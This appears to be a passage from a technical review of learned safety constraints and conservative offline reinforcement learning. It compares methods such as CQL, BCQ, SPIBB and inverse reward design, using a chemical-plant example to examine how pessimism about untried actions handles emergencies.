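Kim and colleagues address this by collecting demonstrations of many different tasks. An operator delivering parcels across town may never have a reason to enter the basement, but an operator delivering to the boiler room does. If that operator goes through the basement, the program learns that it is safe. If the operator takes a long detour instead, the program has real evidence of danger. With more tasks, it is more likely that, for any given action, some expert would have gained by taking it.

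One experiment used a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one. The program had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations by experts who walked to ten different goals. When it learned from only one goal's demonstrations, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each goal and then combining the ten also failed. When the program learned a single constraint from all ten goals together, it approximately recovered the maze.

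Recovering the constraint exactly is much harder. A constraint that assigns a cost to every state-action pair has as many unknowns as there are pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that that many distinct experts are enough to determine it, up to a scale factor, under strict conditions: each expert must be optimal for its own task, the constraint must hold each one back, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. On a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves, that means 400 experts, which they consider too much to ask.

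Kim and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee instead. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, a large enough sample of tasks ensures that the learned constraint works well on average. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the length of a task. A rare emergency has almost no effect on this average, just as it has almost no effect on an overall false-rejection rate. Kim and colleagues also assume that every task has the same physics and the same safety constraints. Demonstrations of more tasks therefore help with the premise about gain but not with the premise that the situation is the same, which fails in the plant because the new leak has changed what throttling does.

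Another remedy is to restrict which constraints the program may consider. In one test, Kim and colleagues gave a simulated robot a speed limit and let the program consider only limits on speed. In another, the robot had to stay on one side of a line, and the program could consider only straight lines. After ten rounds, the error in the learned limit was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position, compared with 0.246 and 0.311 for their adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method. The comparison may be unfair to the original method, because Kim and colleagues had to replace its search over trajectories, a search that is infeasible for tasks with more than a thousand steps.

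A restricted family of constraints can handle actions that nobody has taken. A learned speed limit permits every new maneuver below the limit, including the right response to an emergency. But someone has to know beforehand that speed is the relevant variable. If the danger is ice, a program that can learn only speed limits may learn one that is right for dry roads and apply it on ice. Scobee and Sastry suggest drawing up a library of plausible constraints from knowledge of the system, or penalizing large sets of constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from their likelihood. According to Liu and colleagues, it extends the approach to continuous states by training a neural network, with an added term that penalizes the network for forbidding too much. Favoring the smallest explanation of the expert's behavior is a reasonable default, but it provides no evidence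 about states the expert never had reason to enter.

### Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behavior

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not assume a known reward, so it does not rely on the premise about gain. It describes each policy by its totals of certain features over time, such as speed or time spent close to other cars, with later steps counting for less. It assumes that safety means keeping some weighted sums of these totals below fixed limits. If two policies stay below every limit, any mixture of the two does too. The method therefore allows every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated policies' totals and refuses all others.

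As a simplified example, suppose three safe drivers have the following scores, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Speed | Closeness to other cars | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes, demonstrated |
| Driver B | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes, demonstrated |
| Driver C | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes, demonstrated |
| New policy | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes, a mixture |
| Slow, distant policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

The three drivers' scores form a triangle, and the last policy lies outside it. It drives more slowly than all three drivers and keeps farther from other cars. The demonstrations alone do not show that slow driving is safe, however harmless this policy looks, and on a highway it may not be. An engineer who knows that it is safe would have to add this knowledge separately.

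Lindner and colleagues prove that this strictness is unavoidable. For any policy outside the set of mixtures, there are constraints under which every demonstration is optimal and that policy is unsafe. The set is therefore the largest that safe demonstrations can guarantee to be safe. A method that allows more policies must either give up the guarantee or use other information, such as a known reward, a restricted family of constraints, or physics. This is probably the most important result for learned envelopes, because it means a better algorithm alone cannot remove false rejections.

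The set does allow some new behavior, because it restricts long-run totals rather than individual actions. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars that turned left or right at an intersection, then rewarded the system for going straight, which no demonstration had shown. With around 200 demonstrations, it drove straight safely and earned a high reward. It also stayed safe when the researchers changed the surrounding drivers from very defensive to very aggressive. A system that copied the best demonstration did much worse at going straight and was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

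Lindner and colleagues found that the search occasionally failed to find an acceptable policy when the allowed set was small. The system then used a default controller that stood still before the intersection and earned no reward. Standing still is a good fallback before an intersection but would be dangerous on a railroad crossing.

Kim and colleagues object that a system limited to replaying expert behavior cannot meaningfully generalize and may do extremely badly on a new task. The experiment with going straight suggests that this is too strong, at least when the new task has totals similar to those of the old ones. But they are right about tasks whose only good solution lies outside the mixtures. Emergencies are likely to include such tasks, since a response like flooding takes some features far beyond any demonstrated level.

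### Trading caution against reward

Some methods judge a whole trajectory by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps are safe. If each of 20 steps gets a probability of 0.9, the trajectory gets only 0.12. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that such methods can reject an entire trajectory because of one unfamiliar step. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a high enough reward outweighs real doubt about safety. Their method, SafeQIL, scores each step separately and does not try to recover the constraints.

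SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state *s* comes from the demonstrations. The system mostly receives the ordinary reward in states that look familiar and a penalty of log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is about −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and about −4.6 when φ is 0.01. When the value of an action in an unfamiliar state rises above the value of the demonstrated action in a similar recorded state, training also pushes it down toward that value. This resembles the value penalties of conservative offline reinforcement learning. The system can still pass through unfamiliar states if they soon lead back to familiar ones.

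Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations that people gave by keyboard. The table shows the average reward and, after the slash, the average cost of safety violations. The VICRL method infers a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | No constraints | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
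| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 percent lower than that of the system with no constraints. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, but on two of those it did far worse at the task itself. The human demonstrators violated no constraints and earned more reward than SafeQIL on every task except circling. SafeQIL's caution therefore reduced its reward a lot without making it safe. Some results were also unstable. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across three training runs was 73, slightly more than the average.

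None of these tasks involved an emergency that required a new response, but SafeQIL's design suggests how it would handle one. In the plant, the alarm is the same as always, so the state would look familiar and SafeQIL would not penalize the choice to flood. It would penalize the flooded state that follows, because no demonstration contains one. SafeQIL could choose flooding only if the benefits outweighed that penalty or the plant soon returned to a familiar condition.

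### Terrain the designers never considered

We can draw a similar inference from the reward that designers write down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer named Alice who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only grass and dirt paths in mind, so her reward does not mention lava. If the robot encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive into it.

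They solve this by treating Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she probably chose a reward that produces good behavior in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so rewards that penalize, ignore or even favor lava would all have produced the same behavior there. The robot should therefore consider all three possible, which leaves it uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass.

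A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. Suppose it thinks the reward for crossing a cell of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward would cross whenever that saved time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot score each step by the worst value it considers possible. Lava then scores −10, so the robot goes around.

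"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robots had only 50 noisy measurements instead of a direct indicator of terrain. The task was much harder when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

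Planning for the worst case also requires a zero point, which works much like a fallback. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features of the training route count as zero, the robot tries to follow something like its usual route. The second choice worked best in these tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar kind of route usually still existed, which may not be true in an emergency.

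The robot would treat harmless new terrain as it treats lava. Alice's reward does not cover a pot of gold either, so the robot would consider the same three values for it, score it at −10 and go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this with the same example. Their experiment could not measure how often the robot avoids harmless terrain. Lava was the only new terrain on the test maps, and the score counted only runs that entered it, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly.

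They expect the remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Inverse reward design is well suited to this because the robot's uncertainty shows which terrain it should ask about. Bans learned from demonstrations lack that information. A list that forbids both the courtyard and the basement does not show that the operator deliberately avoided one and never needed the other.

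## How conservative offline reinforcement learning scores untried actions

Constraint inference starts from a known reward function, whereas the plant's log provides a score for how each response turned out. Offline reinforcement learning uses such scores to estimate the value of each action, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Its estimate for an action missing from the log is a guess, and conservative methods keep that guess low or bar the action. They build this caution into the part that chooses actions rather than into a separate envelope. An engineer could also use the same scores in an envelope, but it would treat untried actions no more favorably.

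### Overestimates that nothing corrects

Most of these methods build on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. For each entry in the log, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where *r* is the recorded reward, *s′* is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action *a′* available in the next state, including actions that nobody took there.

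Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, and the program's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will then be about 0.81 on average. In the plant, that would beat throttling's 0.8, so the program would choose a much worse action. It would also use the 0.81 to estimate the value of any earlier action that leads to this state, which would spread the error to those estimates.

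A program that learns by trial and error would soon try the action, receive 0.5 and lower its estimate, but a program limited to a fixed log can't make that correction. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that training then steers the policy toward the actions whose values are too high. The paper lists scores from D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots, on which random movement scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On three records of expert behavior, an ordinary algorithm with no correction for this problem scored −1.9, 0.7 and −0.3, while imitating the same records scored between 107 and 126.

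The problem is less severe when the record is varied. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained several algorithms on 10 million steps of Atari play by a single, partly trained program. Three standard algorithms did poorly, and even the best of the three generally played worse than the program that produced the record. Earlier researchers had found that such algorithms did well with 50 million steps from a program's whole training history. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and diversity of that record. A log in which 979 of 1,000 entries show the same response has very little diversity.

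### Dropping rare actions

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls these mistakes extrapolation error, and its remedy is to keep the policy to states and actions like those in the record. The resulting method is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Fujimoto and colleagues adapted it to problems with a fixed list of actions, where it works as follows:

1. Train a model to imitate the record, so that it gives each action a probability in each state.
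2. Divide each action's probability by that of the most common action in the same state.
3. Drop every action whose ratio is not above a threshold τ.
4. Choose the remaining action with the highest estimated value.

The program applies the same restriction during training, when it takes the maximum over next actions, so the values of dropped actions cannot distort the values of the remaining actions. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives imitation. Fujimoto and colleagues used 0.3.

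In the plant, throttling has a ratio of 1, holding 0.020 and flooding 0.001. Only throttling passes BCQ's threshold, which doesn't take the recorded outcomes into account. With 979 throttlings on record, operators would have had to flood the system 294 times for BCQ to compare the two actions.

A longer log does not help if the proportions stay the same. With 1,000 floodings in a million entries, engineers would know well how flooding turned out in the old leaks, but BCQ would still drop it. The rule is also strictest where operators are most consistent. If they had used ten responses equally often, all ten would pass, but if training and written procedures had led nearly all of them to the same response, BCQ would drop every other one.

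On Atari, BCQ beat every other method in the comparison on all nine games. On most of them, however, it only matched the program that had produced the record, with that program's deliberate random moves turned off. Fujimoto and colleagues call this "closer to robust imitation" than to real learning from a record. The result is unsurprising given their settings, because the recorded program moved at random about 16 percent of the time and otherwise made the move with the highest estimated value. In any given state, every other move therefore appeared less than a tenth as often as the preferred one. If BCQ had modeled the record perfectly, a threshold of 0.3 would have ruled out all the others.

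### Copying past behavior where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that uses counts instead of proportions. It is meant to guarantee that the learned policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, which the paper calls the baseline. The engineer sets a minimum count. If an action appears in the data fewer times than that in some state, SPIBB gives it the same probability there as the baseline did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

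With a minimum count of 10, flooding is the only poorly tested response in the plant. SPIBB therefore floods with probability 0.001, as the operators did, and throttles with probability 0.999. With a minimum of 50, holding is poorly tested too, and SPIBB reproduces the operators' behavior exactly. A second version of SPIBB can lower the probability of a poorly tested action but never raise it. In the plant, that version would never flood, because throttling has the higher average.

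Unlike BCQ, SPIBB can treat a rare action differently as the log grows. In the log of a million entries, flooding's 1,000 trials would pass any reasonable minimum count, so SPIBB would evaluate it by its outcomes. This seems the better rule for rare actions, since the reason to distrust them is a lack of testing, and 1,000 trials are enough. The rule doesn't help with an action that nobody has tried.

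The guarantee is also limited to the environment that produced the record. During the new leak, responding as the operators used to would have an average value of only 0.10, so a policy could match the baseline and still lose the plant.

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, which engineers may not have if people made the decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from the data, proves that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds, and reports little loss in performance. But an estimate based on counts gives an unrecorded action a probability of zero, so a policy that copies the estimated baseline never takes that action.

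Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the cutoff with a sliding limit. The more uncertain an action's value is, the less the policy may depart from the baseline on that action. Their method keeps a safety guarantee and performed significantly better than earlier versions. In the plant, it could raise the probability of flooding above 0.001 if the estimates favored flooding, but only slightly after only one trial.

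### Lowering values away from the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, drops no actions and needs no separate model of past behavior. It changes the quantity that training minimizes, which is normally the squared gap between Q(s,a) and its target *y*, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. CQL minimizes

α · E[log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Σₐ π_β(a|s) Q(s,a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s,a) − y)²],

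where E is an average over the log, π_β is the behavior policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smoothed version of the highest value in the state, so minimizing it pushes down whatever looks best, recorded or not. The sum after it has a minus sign, which pushes up the values of the actions people took. For a common action, the two pushes roughly cancel. For a rare one, the downward push is usually stronger.

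The plant shows how strong it gets. The log has one state and no later steps, so *y* is just the average reward *r*(*a*). Let *d*(*a*) be an action's share of the log, and let *p*(*a*) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b) be its softmax share, which is larger for actions with higher values. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

α[*p*(*a*) − *d*(*a*)] + *d*(*a*)[Q(a) − *r*(*a*)] = 0.

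Dividing by *d*(*a*) and rearranging gives

Q(a) = *r*(*a*) − α[*p*(*a*)/*d*(*a*) − 1].

The softmax shares depend on the values, so the three equations must be solved together. The solution below uses α = 1, chosen only for illustration.

| Response | Share of the log | Average reward | Softmax share | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 0.979 | 0.8 | 0.928 | 0.85 |
| Hold | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.066 | −1.79 |
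| Flood | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.006 | −4.22 |

Flooding did better than holding in the log, but CQL scores it far lower because it is rarer. Throttling's score rises by 0.05 because its share of the log exceeds its softmax share. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL doesn't overstate the value of the policy as a whole, but they note that it may overstate the value of a common action. In the new leak, that action is throttling, whose value estimated from the log is already 0.7 too high.

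The penalty grows as an action becomes rarer, but slowly, because lowering an action's value also reduces its softmax share. The penalty for flooding is 4.8 at one log entry in 1,000 and would be about 11 at one in a million. If the log contained no flooding, the formula would lose the squared gap that limits how far flooding's value falls, and lowering that value would always reduce the loss. Kumar and colleagues avoid this case in their derivation by assuming that every action has some probability in the data. They also note that engineers can confine values to a fixed range, which would leave an unseen action at the bottom of that range.

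Like BCQ, CQL is insensitive to the length of the log. Its formula uses shares, not counts, so a log a thousand times longer with the same proportions produces the same penalty. Engineers can lower α as the log grows, and Kumar and colleagues show that their guarantee then needs a smaller α.

These penalties are popular for good reason. On a dataset that mixed mediocre and expert behavior from a walking robot, CQL scored 98.7, while imitation scored 11.3 and the algorithm without the penalty scored 1.9. The penalty kept the program from pursuing rewards that didn't exist, and the recorded outcomes let it identify the better of the two behaviors.

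### The plant's verdicts compared

Every method throttles when it uses the log's averages, even ordinary Q-learning, so conservatism doesn't cause the mistake. Conservatism starts to matter if someone works out in time the true value of each response in the new leak. The table below shows what happens if engineers put those values into each method but leave the log's frequencies unchanged.

| Method | Choice with the log's averages | Choice with the true values | What the second choice is worth |
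|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Throttle | Flood | 0.9 |
| BCQ, τ = 0.3 | Throttle | Throttle | 0.1 |
| SPIBB, minimum count 10 | Throttle 99.9%, flood 0.1% | Hold 99.9%, flood 0.1% | 0.2 |
| CQL, α = 1 | Throttle | Throttle | 0.1 |

SPIBB does slightly better than BCQ and CQL because it can switch to holding, which operators had tried 20 times. CQL would choose flooding only if α were below about 0.002. The values here are correct by assumption, so all three penalties guard against an error that is no longer present. In practice, the new information would be uncertain, so some caution would be reasonable. But all three methods use only how often people took each action before, and none measures how good the new information is.

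### What a neural network changes

In a table, each action has its own entry, so CQL can push one entry down without changing the others. A neural network computes all values from the same parameters, so changing one value also changes others. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for a single small training step. The change in one action's value is a weighted sum of the pushes on all the actions, and the weight on another action's push is large when the two actions' values depend on the parameters in similar ways.

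This softens the treatment of untried actions that resemble common ones. If operators have often set a valve to 80 and 85 percent, training pushes both values up, and the value for 83 percent rises with them. Flooding is far from any common setting, so its value rises little. The value of an unseen action also need not fall without limit. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of their result for values that are linear in a set of features, assuming the recorded actions exercise every feature. The value of an unseen action is then tied to the values of recorded actions, and pushing it down forever would pull those values away from the recorded rewards.

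The network determines which actions count as similar, and it may get this wrong. Two valve settings may lie close together but on opposite sides of a pressure limit, in which case the dangerous one gets a good score because it resembles the safe one. Kumar and colleagues saw a related failure in an older method that keeps the policy near the record but does not constrain the values. On an expert's record of a hopping robot, the highest value in a sample of random actions rose above the value of the recorded actions by a growing margin, and the robot's performance eventually deteriorated. With CQL, random actions generally kept lower values than the recorded ones.

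The penalty also applies only in recorded states. Kumar and colleagues observe that training never computes a value for an unrecorded state, though the policy may encounter one in use. If the new leak produced a pressure reading that appears nowhere in the log, CQL's formula would contain no term for that state, and the network would rely on what it had learned from nearby ones. It might well carry over both throttling's good score and flooding's bad one. CQL therefore restrains untried actions in recorded states but has no similar safeguard against repeating a familiar action when the state is new.

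### Milder penalties

Rare actions and unseen actions both have uncertain values, but Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a program should treat them differently, because the rare ones may be the most valuable in the record. They mixed expert and random behavior by two simulated robots into records of a million entries each. As the random share rose from 50 to 90 percent, CQL's score fell. We would expect some decline with any method, since there is less expert behavior to learn from, but even the 90 percent mixture held 100,000 expert entries. Their remedy is to sort the entries into clusters and train more often on the small ones, while still penalizing actions outside the data. For the plant, this would mean training more often on the single flooding, but the program would still have only one trial to learn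 from.

In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (SCQ), Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024) reason that neural networks are better at filling in between examples than at going beyond them. SCQ therefore lowers an action's value only if its distance from the nearest action recorded in the same state exceeds a threshold.

By this definition, the single flooding in the log exempts flooding from the penalty, and given the true values, SCQ would choose to flood. The working program, however, uses a network trained to reproduce recorded actions, and it penalizes any action that the network reproduces with more than the average error. A network trained on one flooding in 1,000 entries would probably reproduce it badly, so the program would probably penalize flooding. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that the program may misclassify recorded actions as unfamiliar.

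The next table gives average D4RL scores on simulated running, hopping and walking. Shimizu and colleagues averaged over 15 records, while *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged over 18, so each method's score is comparable only with the CQL score in the same row.

| Method | Average score | CQL's average on the same records | Comparison by |
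|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly conservative Q-learning | 70.0 | 70.4 | Shimizu and colleagues |
| SCQ | 80.3 | 70.4 | Shimizu and colleagues |
| Doubly mild generalization | 81.5 | 73.7 | Lin and colleagues |
| Posterior sampling (PSPO) | 91.2 | 73.7 | Lin and colleagues |

Three of the four beat CQL by a clear margin. The exception is the method from *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which lowers the values of only the unfamiliar actions. Shimizu and colleagues could not reproduce its published scores, so the 70.0 comes from their own run of its code. Doubly mild generalization belongs to a group of methods that, according to Lin and colleagues, give unfamiliar actions a low weight without explicitly penalizing them.

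SCQ's largest gain came on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. It averaged 79.2 over six records, against 50.6 for CQL. The gap may be somewhat misleading, because the CQL scores are identical to those Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, and on these tasks SCQ had an extra term that pulled it toward recorded actions.

SCQ's penalty is milder, but when Shimizu and colleagues removed it, the score fell on six of the seven datasets they tried. On a dataset of mediocre and expert running, it fell from 98.8 to 13.4.

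PSPO appears to be an exception, since Lin and colleagues describe it as free of pessimism. It trains ten models of how the environment responds to actions, gives more weight to those whose predictions agree best with its current value estimates, and learns from transitions drawn from them, subtracting nothing for uncertainty. Other methods also learn from modeled transitions, so the fairest comparison is with the best of those that include pessimism, which averaged 88.2 to PSPO's 91.2. Lin and colleagues report that this difference is significant (*p* = 0.029). That figure fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same 18 pairs would give about 0.06.

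PSPO also keeps a penalty for departing from the behavior policy. Removing the penalty lowered every score, by 5 to 79 percent. In the exact form of the method, an action's probability is its probability under the behavior policy multiplied by a factor that grows with its estimated value. An action with zero probability under the behavior policy therefore keeps zero probability, however high its estimated value. PSPO is not pessimistic about the environment, but past behavior still determines which actions it considers.

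*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) presents a method that also reduces excess pessimism. It learns from several recorded steps at a time instead of one, and it consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL. Its estimates settle closer to the value of the behavior policy, which keeps the learned policy near past behavior. Estimates can therefore become less pessimistic without making the learned policy more likely to try new actions.

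### What the benchmarks leave out

D4RL tests each policy in the simulator that produced the record it was trained on. The robot's joints and weight and the maze's walls stay the same, so whatever worked in the record still works. A method can score well by choosing the best recorded behavior, interpolating between recorded actions, or joining pieces of recorded behavior into something better.

The larger AntMaze tasks require some novelty, because the robot must combine parts of several recorded routes into one that no single recording contains. SCQ's results on these tasks are evidence that milder penalties help with new sequences of familiar steps, which a safety envelope might otherwise block.

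Lin and colleagues also tested PSPO on a task in which a program has to sell off a currency holding while the exchange rate fluctuates. The record was heavily skewed, since the recorded policy did nothing 80 percent of the time. PSPO earned more than the methods it was compared with, so it evidently learned to do more than repeat the most common action. But the exchange rate followed the same kind of random process throughout, and the record already contained the right responses, though they were less common than waiting.

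None of these tests covers the plant's problem, in which the environment changes and the familiar actions stop working. A suitable test might weaken one of a robot's legs after the recording, so that the recorded way of walking makes it fall but some unrecorded way would keep it upright. The robot would need a sensor that detects the damage, since otherwise no policy could respond to it. The test would also need unrecorded movements that do more harm than falling. Without them, the method with the weakest penalty might win because trying something new could never make matters worse.

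## Whether pessimism about untried actions is justified

On the benchmarks, penalties for untried actions usually help a program that will act in the environment where the log was made. It is easier to see why they help, and when they would stop helping, in a simpler problem with one situation, a fixed log of actions and outcomes, and a single choice to make. Researchers call this an offline bandit problem, and the plant's log is an example.

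### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

A program that picks the action with the highest estimate can usually afford to underestimate most actions, because it wouldn't have picked them anyway. But one large overestimate can decide its choice. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, make this exact. Let *f*(*x*) be the true value of an option, *g*(*x*) the program's estimate of it, and *x** the best option. By picking the option with the highest estimate, the program loses at most

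min over *x* of {[*f*(*x**) − *f*(*x*)] + [*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)]} + max over *x* of [*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)].

The minimum is small as long as at least one good option's estimate is not far too low, but the maximum is small only if no option's estimate is far too high.

They illustrate this with 1,000 actions that each either succeed, for a reward of 1, or fail, for a reward of 0. One action succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the log holds 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1 percent of the time, and the log holds one trial of each. At least one of those 999 trials almost certainly succeeded, so that action has an average reward of 1. The best action's average is almost certainly a little below 1. The program therefore picks an action that succeeds 1 percent of the time, and another million trials of the best action would not change this.

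A pessimistic program scores each action at the low end of the range the data allow. Actions with one trial then drop to the bottom, while the best action keeps nearly all of its score. Buckman and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their guarantee without pessimism is useful only if the data are informative about every policy. Full pessimism removes the maximum over policies from the bound, so informative data on one good policy are enough. The penalty has to vary with the uncertainty, since subtracting the same constant from every estimate would not change which action is chosen.

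They admit that the example may look contrived, but argue that most real tasks resemble it. There are far more policies than any log can test, and an enormous number of them are bad while only a few are good. A policy that owes its high estimate to luck is therefore probably bad. Both premises seem right for a chemical plant, where most random sequences of valve movements would end badly. But the second premise is about an untried policy picked at random, and a technician who proposes flooding after seeing the leak isn't picking at random.

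In tests on four simple video games, the results mostly matched the theory's predictions. Pessimism did as well as imitation when the record came from a near-optimal player and better when the record was more varied. The exception was *Freeway*, where the pessimistic program barely improved on imitation, although a program without pessimism played almost perfectly when trained on records with a moderate share of random moves.

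### What it means for data to cover a policy

"Informative data on one good policy" has an exact definition, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, set out in a review of the theory. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. Let d^D(s,a) be the share of log entries with that state and action. The coverage coefficient of π is

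C_π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a).

If the program can represent the relevant values, a pessimistic learner falls short of π by at most an amount proportional to √(C_π/*n*), where *n* is the number of entries. The requirement on the data is called single-policy coverage because C_π has to be small only for π. Without pessimism, it has to be small for every policy the learner might choose.

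The plant has only one state, so the coefficient of a response is 1 divided by its share of the log. That gives about 1.02 for throttling, 50 for holding and 1,000 for flooding. If the log contained no flooding, the coefficient would be infinite, and the guarantee would not apply to flooding.

The comparison policy can be good or bad. The guarantee is therefore that the learner does nearly as well as the best policy the log covers well, which may be much worse than the best possible action. The proof for the one-situation case makes this clear. Let L(a) be a lower bound on the true value V(a) of each action, and let the program choose the action â with the highest bound. For any other action *b*,

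V(b) − V(â) ≤ V(b) − L(â) ≤ V(b) − L(b).

The program's loss relative to *b* is at most the amount by which the bound understates *b*. That amount is small for an action with thousands of trials, but for flooding, which has been tried once, it can be as large as the difference between saving the plant and losing it. A program could therefore lose the plant without violating the guarantee.

According to a survey by Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite. Such assumptions can extend coverage to actions nobody has taken. Jiang and Xie describe a weaker condition that applies when an action's value is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the value of a response changes linearly with the flow rate, and half the log's entries have a rate of 0 and half a rate of 1. A rate of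 5 has an infinite coefficient under the first definition. Under the weaker condition, its coefficient is at most 82, compared with 2 for a rate of 1, so estimating its value equally well takes about 41 times as much data. Collecting that much data may be feasible, but it only helps if the relationship stays linear up to 5. Engineers would have to know that from the physics, because the log has no entries above 1.

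At the other extreme, the log may cover the best action so well that the program doesn't need pessimism. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the best action in a bandit problem makes up more than half the log, choosing the most common action gives an expected loss that shrinks exponentially as the log grows. The paper's bound on the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks only with the square root of the log's length. With two or more situations, however, the paper proves that pessimism achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, whether the log comes from experts or is much more varied. So for the old leaks, copying the operators and being pessimistic are both well supported.

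### One worst case for three attitudes

All of this favors pessimism over taking the averages at face value. But *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that which is better depends on the problems one expects to face. The paper studies rules that score an action by its average outcome plus α/√*n*, where *n* is now the number of trials of that action. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, neutral if zero and optimistic if positive.

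For any α within a certain range, they prove the same worst-case guarantee up to logarithmic factors. The loss is at most of the order of 1/√*n*_min, where *n*_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action, and no rule can improve on that order. The shared guarantee is less informative when some action has hardly any trials. With three actions, their upper bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only once every action has about 270 trials. For the plant, the bound rules out no possible loss. The theory also assumes at least one trial of each action, so it doesn't cover responses missing from the log.

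The rules perform very differently on individual problems. If we swap the values in the 1,000-action example, so that the familiar action succeeds 1 percent of the time and each of the other 999 succeeds 99 percent of the time, a pessimistic rule with α = −2 still picks the familiar action. Xiao and colleagues describe the general case, in which the log contains many trials of bad actions and very few of good ones, so a pessimistic rule picks a bad action and an optimistic rule picks a good one. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses a similar case, in which the best action has the fewest trials, to prove how badly pessimism can do.

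This looks like an emergency in which all the usual responses have stopped working. But the optimist's success also requires that every bad action be well-tried. If some rarely tried actions are harmful too, the optimist may pick one of them.

Xiao and colleagues use this to defend pessimism. Suppose *m* of *k* actions, drawn at random, have a great many trials and the others have one each. They prove that pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism with probability at least

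1 − *m*!(*k* − *m*)!/*k*!.

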